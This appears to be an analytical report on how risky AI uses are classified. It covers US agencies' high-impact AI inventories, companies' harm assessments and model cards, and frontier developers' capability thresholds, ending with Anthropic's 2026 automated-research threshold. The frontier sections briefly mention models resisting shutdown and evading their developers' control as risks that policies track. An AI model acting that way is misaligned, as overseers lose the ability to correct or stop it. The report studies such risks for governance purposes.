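A change at HHS shows how much a tool's classification can depend on its description. In 2024 the department listed a tool for "triaging" reports about the safety of children it had released from its care, which would recommend which reports to handle first. The 2025 inventory lists a very similar tool for "structuring" those reports, with no mention of priorities, and HHS judged it not high-impact. The lower label makes sense if the department removed the ranking, but if it only rewrote the entry, the tool is as risky as before.

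### The dispute over "a principal basis"

Agencies most often justified an exclusion by saying that the output was not a principal basis for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that this makes the definition extremely narrow. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, questioned whether HHS was reading the definition faithfully or opportunistically, and complained that the published justification was only two sentences long.

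Agencies may be giving too much weight to human review. Just Security made this criticism of the DHS inventory for 2024, when the department first presumed that all its immigration uses affected rights, then dropped that presumption for some because a person checks the output. People tend to defer to automated results, and a result can enter an investigation even after someone has reviewed it. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) explains that OMB's current instructions require agencies to consider the output and its risks whether or not a human oversees the decision.

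Review by an officer is therefore a weak reason for excluding a system. That the system only supplies an address is a better kind of reason, because it concerns the output, but officials still have to ask what depends on the address.

Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden administration's policy, would prefer to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Officials could answer that more consistently, because they would not have to judge how much the output influenced the person using it. But more systems would fall into the upper tier, perhaps many more, since a program that only files documents can also be part of a decision-making process. The EU's phrase "appreciably influences" falls somewhere between the two tests and again requires a judgement about how much influence the output has.

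### Agencies mostly agree with themselves

Comparing the same uses over time gives a more favourable picture. Brookings used agency and name to match more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those in the upper tier in 2024, 175 (85%) stayed there under the new definition and 32 dropped out. Eight others moved up, including some involved in medical billing and diagnosis.

If the matched set is taken as exactly 1,000 uses, these numbers give a kappa of about 0.87, higher than almost any figure for harm labels or legal tiers. But agreement was much easier to reach here, because the same agency supplied both labels and could look up the first before choosing the second. The result shows that agencies tend to keep their labels, even across a change of president, but it doesn't show whether another agency would have chosen the same ones.

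The 32 downgrades are also not a random sample. Nine were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and some of these help FBI field offices decide which threats to look at first. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency again gave the reason that the output was not the principal basis for a decision.

### What happened at the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the required safeguards in place for high-impact AI uses or stop those uses. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the VA filled in all nine safeguard fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. It moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them, so the requirements no longer applied to those four.

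Other agencies removed the high-impact label from some of their systems. The Environmental Protection Agency did so for its AI records management system, and the Department of Energy did so for two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The Energy Department's changes look like plausible corrections, because a general office assistant is seldom a principal basis for decisions. An agency might well find such mistakes as a deadline approaches, but that is also when a lower label saves the most work. The department did not respond to questions about its reasons.

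DHS updated its inventory only in July. Its changes, which FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes, went in several directions:

- It moved an airport screening tool called Answer Engine up to high-impact.
- It moved a facial recognition search of visa records down, explaining that the tool only serves as an advanced search function.
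- It moved the CBP traveller app down without an explanation, and deleted the safeguard information it had already published.
- It returned ICE's licence plate reader to pilot status, which can exempt a tool from the full safeguards, although the reader had been operational since September 2025.

An agency that gives a use a lower label has fewer duties and also reports less about it, because OMB requires the safeguard fields only for fully deployed high-impact uses. AI Analytics reports that about 71% of the 445 high-impact uses in the national file have nothing entered for any given safeguard, but many of those uses were not yet deployed, so agencies did not have to fill in the fields. Brookings gives a more useful figure, that over 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information, although agencies may have done work they did not report. The evidence is clearer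 for Mobile Fortify, the app that ICE agents use to identify people by their faces. ICE itself reported in January that it had not finished the app's impact assessment, though it had been using the app since May 2025.

The inventories also go out of date quickly. The FBI listed 50 uses in January 2026, but in August its chief AI officer said it had 139 approved uses, according to FedScoop (2026). She expected some of the new uses to be high-impact, but the public won't see which until the next inventory.

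### Different procedures for the same rule

OMB's 2025 memo required every agency to publish a plan for complying with it. The plans differ widely in how agencies decide which uses are high-impact.

| Agency | How it identifies high-impact uses | Waivers |
|---|---|---|
| DHS | Its own risk framework | Needs a written risk assessment and yearly review; has not disclosed any |
| General Services Administration | A safety team reviews candidates | Requests go to the AI chief and a senior board; has not disclosed any |
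| Transportation | An expert committee advises the AI chief | A central system records them |
| Labor | An impact assessment form that assigns a risk category | Expects none |
| HHS | Metrics still to be developed | Procedure still to be developed |
| Court Services and Offender Supervision | A governance body still working out its procedure | Policy in development; expects none |

HHS identified two high-impact uses among the nearly 450 in its AI inventory. Its *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (September 2025) listed "clear metrics to evaluate potential high-impact use" among the things the department still intended to develop, with work continuing through the next financial year. Agencies had to publish their inventories four months later. Unless HHS had finished the metrics by then, its divisions classified their uses without shared metrics.

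In *Who Governs Government AI*, an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, Langevin (2026) accepts that agencies face different risks and need room to evaluate them in their own setting, since a tool that supports doctors can do different harm from one that supports the police. But she objects to differences in process, where agencies interpret the minimum safeguards differently or design their own waiver procedures. A hospital and a space agency should have different numbers of high-impact uses because their risks differ, but this does not explain why one office works from a checklist and another has not yet written one.

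By this standard, NASA's low count could be entirely justified, but the gap between HHS and the VA remains unexplained. Nobody can tell from the labels alone which differences are justified. OMB could test this by giving several agencies the same 20 descriptions and comparing their answers, much as Hanif and colleagues did with 16 volunteers.

Langevin attributes much of the unevenness to capacity. Large departments have technical staff and established review bodies, while the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency has few resources and works in one of the most sensitive areas, criminal justice. This argument is convincing for small agencies but less so for HHS, which has the largest AI inventory in the government. Langevin also notes that the problem is older than the current memo, since a study of earlier federal AI policy could verify fewer than 40% of the actions it required.

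Waivers were meant to be the publicly visible way to exempt AI systems from the safeguards, because agencies must publish a summary of each one. In autumn 2025, FedScoop found about 20 compliance plans, and no agency stated in its plan that it had granted a waiver. By April 2026, the Department of Energy was one of the few agencies using one.

The low number of waivers is weak evidence that agencies were meeting the requirements, given the 110 exclusions. An excluded use needs no waiver because the safeguards never applied to it, so an agency that finds a requirement inconvenient has more to gain from contesting the label than from seeking a waiver. The two procedures also seem poorly coordinated. The Energy waiver lets a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory skip independent review, but the department had classified the tool as not high-impact, which should already have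 exempted it.

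## How companies identify and record harms

Most companies keep their risk assessments private, so outsiders have to rely mainly on the documents that developers publish with their models and on what employees tell researchers.

### What model cards contain

A *model card* is a short document that describes an AI model, including what it is for and where it might fail. Rao and colleagues collected the July 2024 versions of the cards on Hugging Face, a website where companies and individuals share AI models. They searched for sections on topics such as risks, limitations, bias and misuse, then used GPT-4o to extract each risk. In a check of 50 cards, GPT-4o's output agreed with human annotations 90% of the time.

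| | Cards | Share of all cards |
|---|---|---|
| All model cards | 461,181 | 100% |
| With a section related to risk | 64,116 | 14% |
| With something substantive in that section | 9,668 | 2% |
| With distinct risk text, counting copies once | 2,672 | 0.6% |

About 85% of the risk sections had no substantive content. In 52,983 of them, the author had left the default template unchanged, so the section contained only a prompt for details of the risks. About one card in seven has a risk heading, but only about one in 50 covers risk, so counting headings overstates the coverage.

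The share of model cards with substantive risk text has fallen sharply. In a snapshot from October 2022, 4,179 of 32,111 cards (13%) had such text. By 2024, the number of these cards had more than doubled, but the total had grown 14-fold. Rao and colleagues suspect that many newer models are adapted from existing ones and that their cards reuse the original's risk section.

The 2% figure is a poor guide to how many companies assess risk. Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, and many of the cards presumably belong to hobbyists, students and people who have slightly altered someone else's model. A large company may also keep its assessment in internal files, which the study could not cover. The figure matters more to deployers, because a business that picks a model from the site will usually learn nothing about its risks from the card.

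Even the cards with content vary in usefulness. Some contain only a warning that a model "makes mistakes". Others list problems with texts longer than 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which a deployer can test for and work around.

### What developers, researchers and journalists notice

Rao and colleagues compared the risks in model cards with those in the MIT repository of researchers' frameworks and with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database. They sorted all three sets into the repository's seven domains. The table combines the bias and toxicity domain with the technical failures domain.

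| Kind of risk | Developers' cards | Researchers' frameworks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, toxicity and technical failures | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | under 1% | 7% | 2% |

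Developers mostly write about what they can see when they build and test a model, while researchers write far more about its effects on society. Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups overlook malicious use and misinformation. They describe these as the largest share of incidents, but that is true only if the two domains are combined (35%) and the others are counted separately. Bias and toxicity is the largest single domain, at 27%, followed by technical failures at 24%.

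The gap on malicious use is still large. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone make up 15% of incidents. In one, criminals used deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada. The card for one text-to-video model lists the risk that it "outputs realistic faces". Scammers need that ability, but the entry doesn't mention scams, so a deployer might not think of them.

None of the three columns measures how common each harm is. The developers' column counts copied text every time it appears, so a warning on a popular model can count hundreds of times. The researchers' column depends on how many frameworks mention a risk. The incident column depends on news coverage, since the database draws on 4,406 news reports for the 869 incidents.

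News coverage favours harms with an identifiable victim, date and culprit. A deepfake of a politician can make the news even if it fools nobody, but there is no obvious day to report a gradual decline in job quality. The low share of social and economic harm among reported incidents is therefore weak evidence that researchers worry about it too much. Rao and colleagues make the same point and describe researchers' attention to such harms as forward-looking.

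The sources also describe different things. A model card describes a model that people could use for many purposes, while an incident record describes a particular product and the people it affected. De Miguel Velazquez (2025), in *Beyond Templates*, cites her earlier finding that 69% of recorded AI harms arise when people interact with a system, and contrasts it with research in which under 10% of safety evaluations covered such harms. The 69% covers many kinds of harm, including fraud, so it doesn't conflict with the 2% for overreliance. Even careful tests of the model alone will miss most of these harms.

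Social media could reveal some of the harms that the news misses. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) describes software that sorts large numbers of posts about AI by the harm they report. The software detected surges in posts about the privacy and security of AI agents, and about grief over AI companions, after particular product releases and events. A company could learn of a problem this way well before anyone revised a taxonomy. But people post only about harms they notice, and an applicant rejected by a biased program may not know that a program was involved.

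### How an assessment runs inside a company

The best description of companies' internal procedures comes from the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit organisation with corporate members, which consulted more than 60 companies in 2024. In *AI Governance Behind the Scenes*, Berrick (2024) found that the companies generally take the same four steps, though not always in the same order. They decide that a system needs an assessment, gather information about it, weigh its risks and benefits, and then choose and test safeguards.

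Companies differ in how they identify and record harms. Some reassess a system at several points, such as before development, before launch and after a major change. Some have too many products to assess each one, so they use one assessment for several "comparable" uses, but there is little guidance on what makes two uses comparable. A company that groups its uses broadly does fewer assessments but may miss a risk that only one use poses.

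The team that wants the system usually fills in the questionnaire. This might be a product team building a chatbot or a human resources department buying an analytics tool. Several companies expect that team to consult engineers, data scientists and risk staff. One company sends some questions straight to its technical and legal teams because it knows the requesting team can't answer them.

Many deployers struggle to get the facts they need from vendors. Suppose an electricity supplier asks a chatbot vendor what data the underlying model was trained on. The salesperson may lack the technical knowledge to answer, the vendor may consider the answer a trade secret, or the model's developer may never have told the vendor. Some companies also ask well-known vendors fewer questions, which saves time but means they rely partly on the vendor's reputation instead of an assessment.

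Berrick found no common approach to deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Some companies place each use on a grid of risks and benefits and send the riskiest to a committee, and sometimes to the chief executive. The acceptable level of risk can vary even within a company. One accepted no cybersecurity risk but would accept some risk in lending to teenagers. Many companies also found it hard to tell whether their safeguards had reduced a risk enough, partly because a chatbot that does well in tests may behave differently with real customers.

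Many companies use assessments to look for both harm to the people a system might affect and threats to the business, such as employees pasting trade secrets into an outside tool. Risk managers who conclude that a use is very risky may meet resistance from leaders who want to launch it. The assessment then has little influence on whether the system launches, and the risk managers may have to concentrate on safeguards instead.

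Berrick reports what "many" or "some" companies do but gives no counts, so the research is better evidence of the range of practices than of how common each one is. Companies that volunteer to discuss their AI governance are probably better prepared than most.

### Which harms developers put first

In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) studied how individual developers choose between risks. They interviewed 35 IBM developers, each from a different team, who build AI agents for areas such as customer support and IT. Each developer rated how relevant various risks were to their product. The researchers then picked five at random from the risks each developer had rated relevant, and asked the developer to rank them and explain the order.

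Developers mostly ranked risks by their effect on the product. Fourteen considered whether a risk would make the agent worse at its task, 13 whether it would put off users, 12 how serious a failure would be after launch, and 11 whether it could lead to a rule being broken. They paid less attention to harm to society, such as lost jobs. One developer gave a low rank to the risk that the agent would exploit users' trust, because the product's road map scheduled work on it for much later.

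Commercial motives sometimes protect other people too. One developer gave high priority to leaks of personal data because clients always ask about them. Developers also tended to give higher priority to risks they did not yet know how to fix, rather than favouring the easy ones. But it is not obvious how a harm to someone who is neither a client nor a user would become a priority.

Responsibility was often unclear. Fifteen of the 35 said they had limited control over risks that came from another team's component or that they saw as someone else's job. One developer described himself as "the tech guy" and left regulatory concerns to the organisation. Another developer's agent depended on a tool with a security flaw that the tool's team did not consider a priority.

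IBM had an AI ethics board and company-wide governance software at the time. Even so, nine developers said they relied on their own judgement and that agents were too new for established practices or clear responsibilities. The researchers did not check how well the board's work covered agents, so guidance may have existed but not reached these teams.

The study covers one company, and all the participants had already worked on reducing risks, so developers elsewhere may do less. Each developer also ranked only the risks they had called relevant, so the ranking can show that developers put job losses below accuracy, but not how many harms they had dismissed beforehand.

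### Who takes part, and when

A much larger body of research supports the findings from interviews at one company, which could have reflected that company's culture. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than building and releasing products. More than 120 also found that the people responsible for this work often lack the necessary training.

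The same review found progress. Before about 2022, checks for unfair outcomes were mostly improvised, and some developers found biases by chance or discussed them informally. Studies since 2023 more often describe dedicated staff, set procedures and internal databases of user-reported failures. Good documentation now counts towards some employees' performance targets. In one of the more convincing studies, Vaast interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they saw a shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

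Companies have begun to involve users in testing, but mostly after the main features are final and often through intermediaries such as user researchers. At that stage, a user can report that a chatbot gives bad advice about unpaid bills, but cannot realistically suggest that it avoid the subject altogether.

Who takes part affects which harms are listed. In a survey covered by the review, Jakesch and colleagues found that AI practitioners were more likely than the public to put fairness first, while the public cared more about safety and privacy. This fits the pattern in model cards, where bias is the largest category and privacy one of the smallest. *ECHO* (2025), which proposes a way for different groups to anticipate harms together, warns that assessors' biases can narrow the range of harms they consider.

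Training matters because people can misuse a good tool. In one study in the review, many practitioners ran every fairness measure their software offered without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. In another, participants tried to remove bias against women by deleting the data on sex. This often fails because a program can infer sex from other details, and the deletion makes the bias harder to measure. Both groups could have recorded in good faith that they had dealt with discrimination.

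Most of this evidence comes from people describing their own work. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, while only three used contextual inquiry, which involves observing people at work, and two used controlled experiments. Only nine included participants from Asia. Employees may have learned to talk about responsible AI more fluently since 2019, which would look like progress in an interview even if their products had not changed.

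### Do tools for anticipating harm work?

Researchers have built software to help teams think of harms they would otherwise miss. *RiskLens* (2026) describes four examples:

- *AHA!* uses a language model to write short examples of how a system's failure could affect different people.
- *ExploreGen* suggests possible uses of a technology and sorts them by the AI Act's risk categories.
- *BLIP* extracts and summarises the undesirable effects of digital technologies from online articles.
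- *Farsight* finds news about incidents that resemble what a developer is building, and suggests uses, affected people and harms that the developer can edit.

Other projects focus on who takes part or on the final document. *AI LEGO* (2025) is meant for teams of developers, product managers and designers at an early stage, when the design is still easy to change. In *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024), Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues developed a template with 14 AI practitioners and six compliance experts, because existing reports often covered a single aspect, such as privacy, and left out how people would use the system.

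Little is known about whether such tools prevent harm. Berman, Goyal and Madaio found in a systematic review, cited by De Miguel Velazquez, that researchers often test whether responsible AI tools are easy to use but seldom test whether they achieve their purpose. A developer may enjoy using a tool and list 20 harms with it, but still miss one that later injures someone.

A better test would give the tool to half of a group of similar teams, then compare the harms each half identified, the changes they made and the problems their products later caused. This would take years and require many products. A quicker test could use old designs whose failures are already known, as long as the participants did not know these cases and the language model behind the tool had no information about them. That condition is hard to meet when the tool searches the news.

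A tool will also miss harms that its sources leave out. One that searches incident reports will suggest many scams but few slow changes to working life. A language model can suggest harms that have never made the news, but it may produce so many that the team has to choose among them. Farsight's own raters barely agreed on which of its suggested harms were likely or severe. Such tools therefore seem more useful for finding possible harms than for deciding what to do about them.

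### A committee is easier to set up than monitoring

Surveys can show how widespread a practice is, which interviews cannot. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey, which is now dated. In early 2024, the researchers surveyed executives at 1,000 companies with annual revenue of about $500 million or more. They scored each company from 0 to 100 on its organisation (policies, training, support from leaders) and on its operations (safeguards in actual AI systems). Nine per cent reached the top level for organisation, 0.8% reached it for operations, and none reached it for both.

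The researchers conclude that companies plan better than they act, but the scoring exaggerates the difference. Companies received partial credit for half-developed policies, but a safeguard scored 100 if it was fully in operation and 0 otherwise. A company that had half-finished every policy and safeguard would therefore score about 50 for organisation and 0 for operations.

The operations score also covered only the risks that the executive had called relevant. If each risk has the same number of safeguards, a company that names two risks and deals fully with both scores 100, while one that names six and deals fully with only three scores 50, even though it has dealt with more risks. Reuel and colleagues found that companies naming more risks had lower scores. They attribute this to the difficulty of managing many risks, but it could also be because companies don't lose points for risks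 they never looked for.

In the same survey, 88% of companies said the developers of the underlying models should be responsible for reducing the risks of generative AI, but Berrick found that deployers often cannot get information from those developers. A supplier that relies on the developer to reduce the risks, and cannot find out what the developer has done, has no basis for judging whether its own customers are safe.

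Newer Australian figures distinguish more clearly between committees and monitoring. Fifth Quadrant, the research firm behind the country's Responsible AI Index, built an online self-assessment for the 2025 edition, and nearly 250 organisations completed it. The firm's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* reports how many had adopted each practice.

| Practice | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
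| Involving business leaders in responsible AI | 53% |
| An AI risk or governance committee | 45% |
| Reviewing training data and algorithms for bias | 32% |
| A way for members of the public to seek redress for harm | 21% |
| Robust processes to detect unintended consequences, declining performance and new risks after launch | 20% |
| Oversight suited to systems that learn or act on their own | 17% |

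Since 45% of the organisations have a committee and only 20% have robust monitoring, at least a quarter must have a committee without robust monitoring. A committee can approve a chatbot because it tested well, but only monitoring will reveal that its answers got worse after the vendor updated the model. Another 34% of organisations said they planned to start monitoring for declining performance.

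These answers come from the organisations themselves, and nobody checked them. Respondents decided what counted as "robust", and organisations that choose to take such a test probably care about the subject more than most. Fifth Quadrant argues that the average score of 44 out of 100 is a fair picture of the country because the main index gave 43. But the main index also relies on self-assessment, so both scores could be too high. The firm also argues that organisations are not overrating themselves, because they rated their own ability at 5.9 out of 10, but that is equivalent to 59 out of 100, which is higher than their average score of 44.

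If organisations exaggerate what they do, the real share that monitors its systems after launch is below 20%, which would make the figures more worrying. Exaggeration would affect the comparison between committees and monitoring less than it would affect the totals, because the same people answered both questions. However, they could more easily be mistaken about a process than about whether a committee exists.

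### What model developers report at release

Large AI developers usually publish a report when they release a model, and outsiders can check what it covers. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 such reports and 248 later sources, most of them by third parties. The paper covers seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. It leaves out tests for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons, which developers handle through separate policies.

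Each source received a score from 0 to 3 on each topic. A vague mention scored 1, a result with little explanation scored 2, and an evaluation with enough detail to understand it scored 3. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64.

Part of that gap comes from how the researchers chose their sources. They searched for third-party work topic by topic and kept only peer-reviewed papers, so a third-party study that ignored privacy did not get a zero for it, whereas a developer's report got a zero for every topic it left out. The developers' score is low even without the comparison, since an average below 1 means that a typical report gives less than a vague mention.

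Developers also differ in what they cover. Meta averaged 2.75 on environmental costs, while Anthropic and Mistral scored 0. Cohere averaged 2.0 on unequal performance, and Anthropic averaged 0.67. Customers could not use these companies' release reports to compare their models on either topic.

Coverage has changed over time as well. The table gives the average scores for models released in the third quarter of each year.

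| Quarter | Models | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2022 | 4 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| Q3 2023 | 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Q3 2024 | 22 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Q3 2025 | 11 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

Environmental reporting clearly declined. The researchers also describe a decline in reporting on bias, and some developers, including Meta, did report less about bias with later models. But the average for bias reporting recovered in the last quarter of the study. Each quarter included so few models that a couple of detailed reports can change the average substantially.

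A low score means that a company published little, though it may have tested more. The researchers therefore interviewed ten people at for-profit and non-profit developers in September 2025. One said that bias gets reasonable attention but the company plays it down because of the political climate. Another said that companies leave out environmental impacts because they do not want to look bad.

The interviewees said that sensitive content gets the most attention because it is easier to measure and because an offensive answer can embarrass the company. One said that evaluations often run only if they help a product sell, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. The IBM developers ranked risks in much the same way.

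Independent researchers can test a released model for bias without the developer's help, but they cannot measure how much electricity its training used or what the people who labelled its data earned. Only 8% of developers' reports mentioned those workers. Even a developer willing to report the environmental impact of training may be unable to work it out, because the impact depends partly on where the data centres are, and some cloud providers won't reveal that.

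Once a model is released, the most important questions are how people use it and whom it harms. Tanjaya and Pratt write in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* that the field is only beginning to answer these questions, although billions of people use products built on foundation models.

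## How frontier AI developers apply their own risk thresholds

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, assess catastrophic risks separately from problems such as bias. Each has a *frontier safety policy*, in which it names a few severe risks and sets a *capability threshold* for each. The threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or stop.

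For biological weapons, a company might set the threshold at the point where a model could significantly help a science graduate make a known weapon. Before release, it tests the model on laboratory questions and asks specialists how useful the answers would be. If the model has crossed the threshold, the company adds filters to block dangerous answers and protects the model's files from theft. If those safeguards are too weak, it can withhold the model.

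Frontier AI developers base capability thresholds on what a model can do, regardless of who uses it, while the AI Act's tiers depend mostly on what a provider sells a system for. The developer also writes the threshold, so it can change the threshold as well as its own assessment of whether a model has reached it.

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates the company's own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic will not promise to follow alone. Its reason is that if one careful developer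 stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

### Three companies, three sets of thresholds

The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy with OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework and the thresholds in Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Lower: significantly helps people with basic technical training make a known weapon. Higher: replaces the rare experts needed for a novel one | High: helps such people make a known weapon. Critical: helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new one without human help | Helps groups with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm |
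| Cyber | No threshold in this policy | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: attacks well-protected systems without human help | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm |
| AI research | Could replace all the company's researchers, or doubles the pace of AI progress | High: like giving every researcher a good mid-career assistant. Critical: fully automated research, or progress five times as fast | Makes progress substantially faster than in the past, or could replace a research team |
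| Who decides | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". It defines them as levels at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, as quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The April 2026 update to the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) merged the treatment of AI research with that of models that pursue their own goals. In some areas, it also added "tracked capability levels", which the company monitors alongside the critical ones.

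Because their rules differ, developers could classify the same model differently. Suppose a model could run an automated laboratory and make a known, regulated pathogen without human help. OpenAI would classify the model as Critical, but it might not cross Anthropic's higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. That threshold assumes a team with millions of dollars that, without the model, would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

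A model with exceptional hacking skills would cross a threshold at OpenAI and probably at Google DeepMind. Anthropic's main policy has no cyber threshold, but the company has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal requirements, which covers cyberattacks.

The research thresholds are furthest apart. Anthropic defines doubled progress as two years' worth in one. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and three times as much efficiency, so models improve ninefold on this measure. Doubling the pace would mean 81-fold progress in a year, because the gains from the two years multiply. By the same arithmetic, OpenAI's fivefold pace would mean about 59,000-fold progress. A company whose AI had exactly doubled its pace of progress could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold and still be far from OpenAI's Critical level.

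The companies also treat evidence differently. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so its experts build an argument from whatever evidence they have. OpenAI runs automated tests, then closer studies by experts. Google DeepMind (2025) describes early-warning tests followed by a broader assessment, which ends with an explicit decision about whether the risk is acceptable.

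All three companies make the final decision themselves. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, normally learn of a decision after the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer have made it. Anthropic needs their approval of the risk report only if its case relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models.

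Google DeepMind's governance body must approve a written safety case before broad release, according to a summary by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas. An independent review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the tracked levels but finds that the new governance section lacks detail and that outside accountability is limited.

### What Europe and California add

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives these policies a common structure. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, which published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary but is one way to show compliance with the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

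The safety chapter names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over AI
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

A signatory must also look for other systemic risks its model could pose. It then writes scenarios for each risk, gathers outside information, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It compares the result with acceptance criteria it has already written down, leaving a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory must add safeguards or hold the model back, then repeat the assessment.

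This procedure removes some differences between companies, since every signatory must include cyberattacks. It does not make their ratings comparable, because each developer chooses its own acceptance criteria and the Code allows estimates to be expressed as a word such as "moderate", a risk matrix or a number. The problems Cox found in risk matrices can therefore occur here too.

Commitment 8 requires a signatory to assign four responsibilities: overseeing systemic risk at board level, managing it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and giving the board independent assurance, for instance through internal audit. The signatory must also provide enough staff, money and computing power, and encourage employees to raise concerns. An executive who wants to launch a product may be responsible for its risks, but someone who isn't responsible for the product should also monitor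 them.

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, puts numbers on severity. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
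- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

The law excludes harm from information that a model repeats if people could easily have found it elsewhere.

OpenAI's definition of "severe harm" starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If an AI carried out a cyberattack without human supervision and destroyed $2 billion of property, the attack would count as catastrophic under California's SB 53 but fall far below OpenAI's threshold. Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, gives existential threats as an example, and addresses SB 53's definition in separate compliance documents. A company can therefore honestly report a low catastrophic risk under its own policy and still have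 a risk to manage under state law.

### How Anthropic's research threshold came to be met

Anthropic made several judgements in 2026 about whether AI was speeding up its own research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed much of the evidence.

| Date in 2026 | Who | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 is below the threshold |
| August | Anthropic | Progress is faster, but by less than a factor of two |
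| 5 November | METR | Progress is about twice as fast |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.2 does not meet the threshold, though this is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic | The company has met the threshold |

The first and last entries use different thresholds. In February, Anthropic assessed whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It replaced that test later the same month, clarified the new one in April and revised it in July. Part of the change from "below" to "met" may therefore be due to the changes in the threshold.

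Anthropic (2026) admitted in February that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that its models had reached the old threshold, and that doing so took more subjective assessments than it would like. METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but found the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate. The report relied partly on a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its conclusion on other evidence, including its own tests. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely.

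The dispute in August was about a narrow margin. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR could also read the private version. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), which compares the two versions, Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two. Anthropic considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one set of figures in the private report.

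Describing 1.97 as "less than two" was accurate but gave readers little idea of how close the company was to the threshold. In Anthropic's ninefold example, a pace of 1.97 would mean about 76-fold progress in a year, compared with 81-fold at the threshold.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not.

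In a broader study published the same day, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who took the findings to show that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

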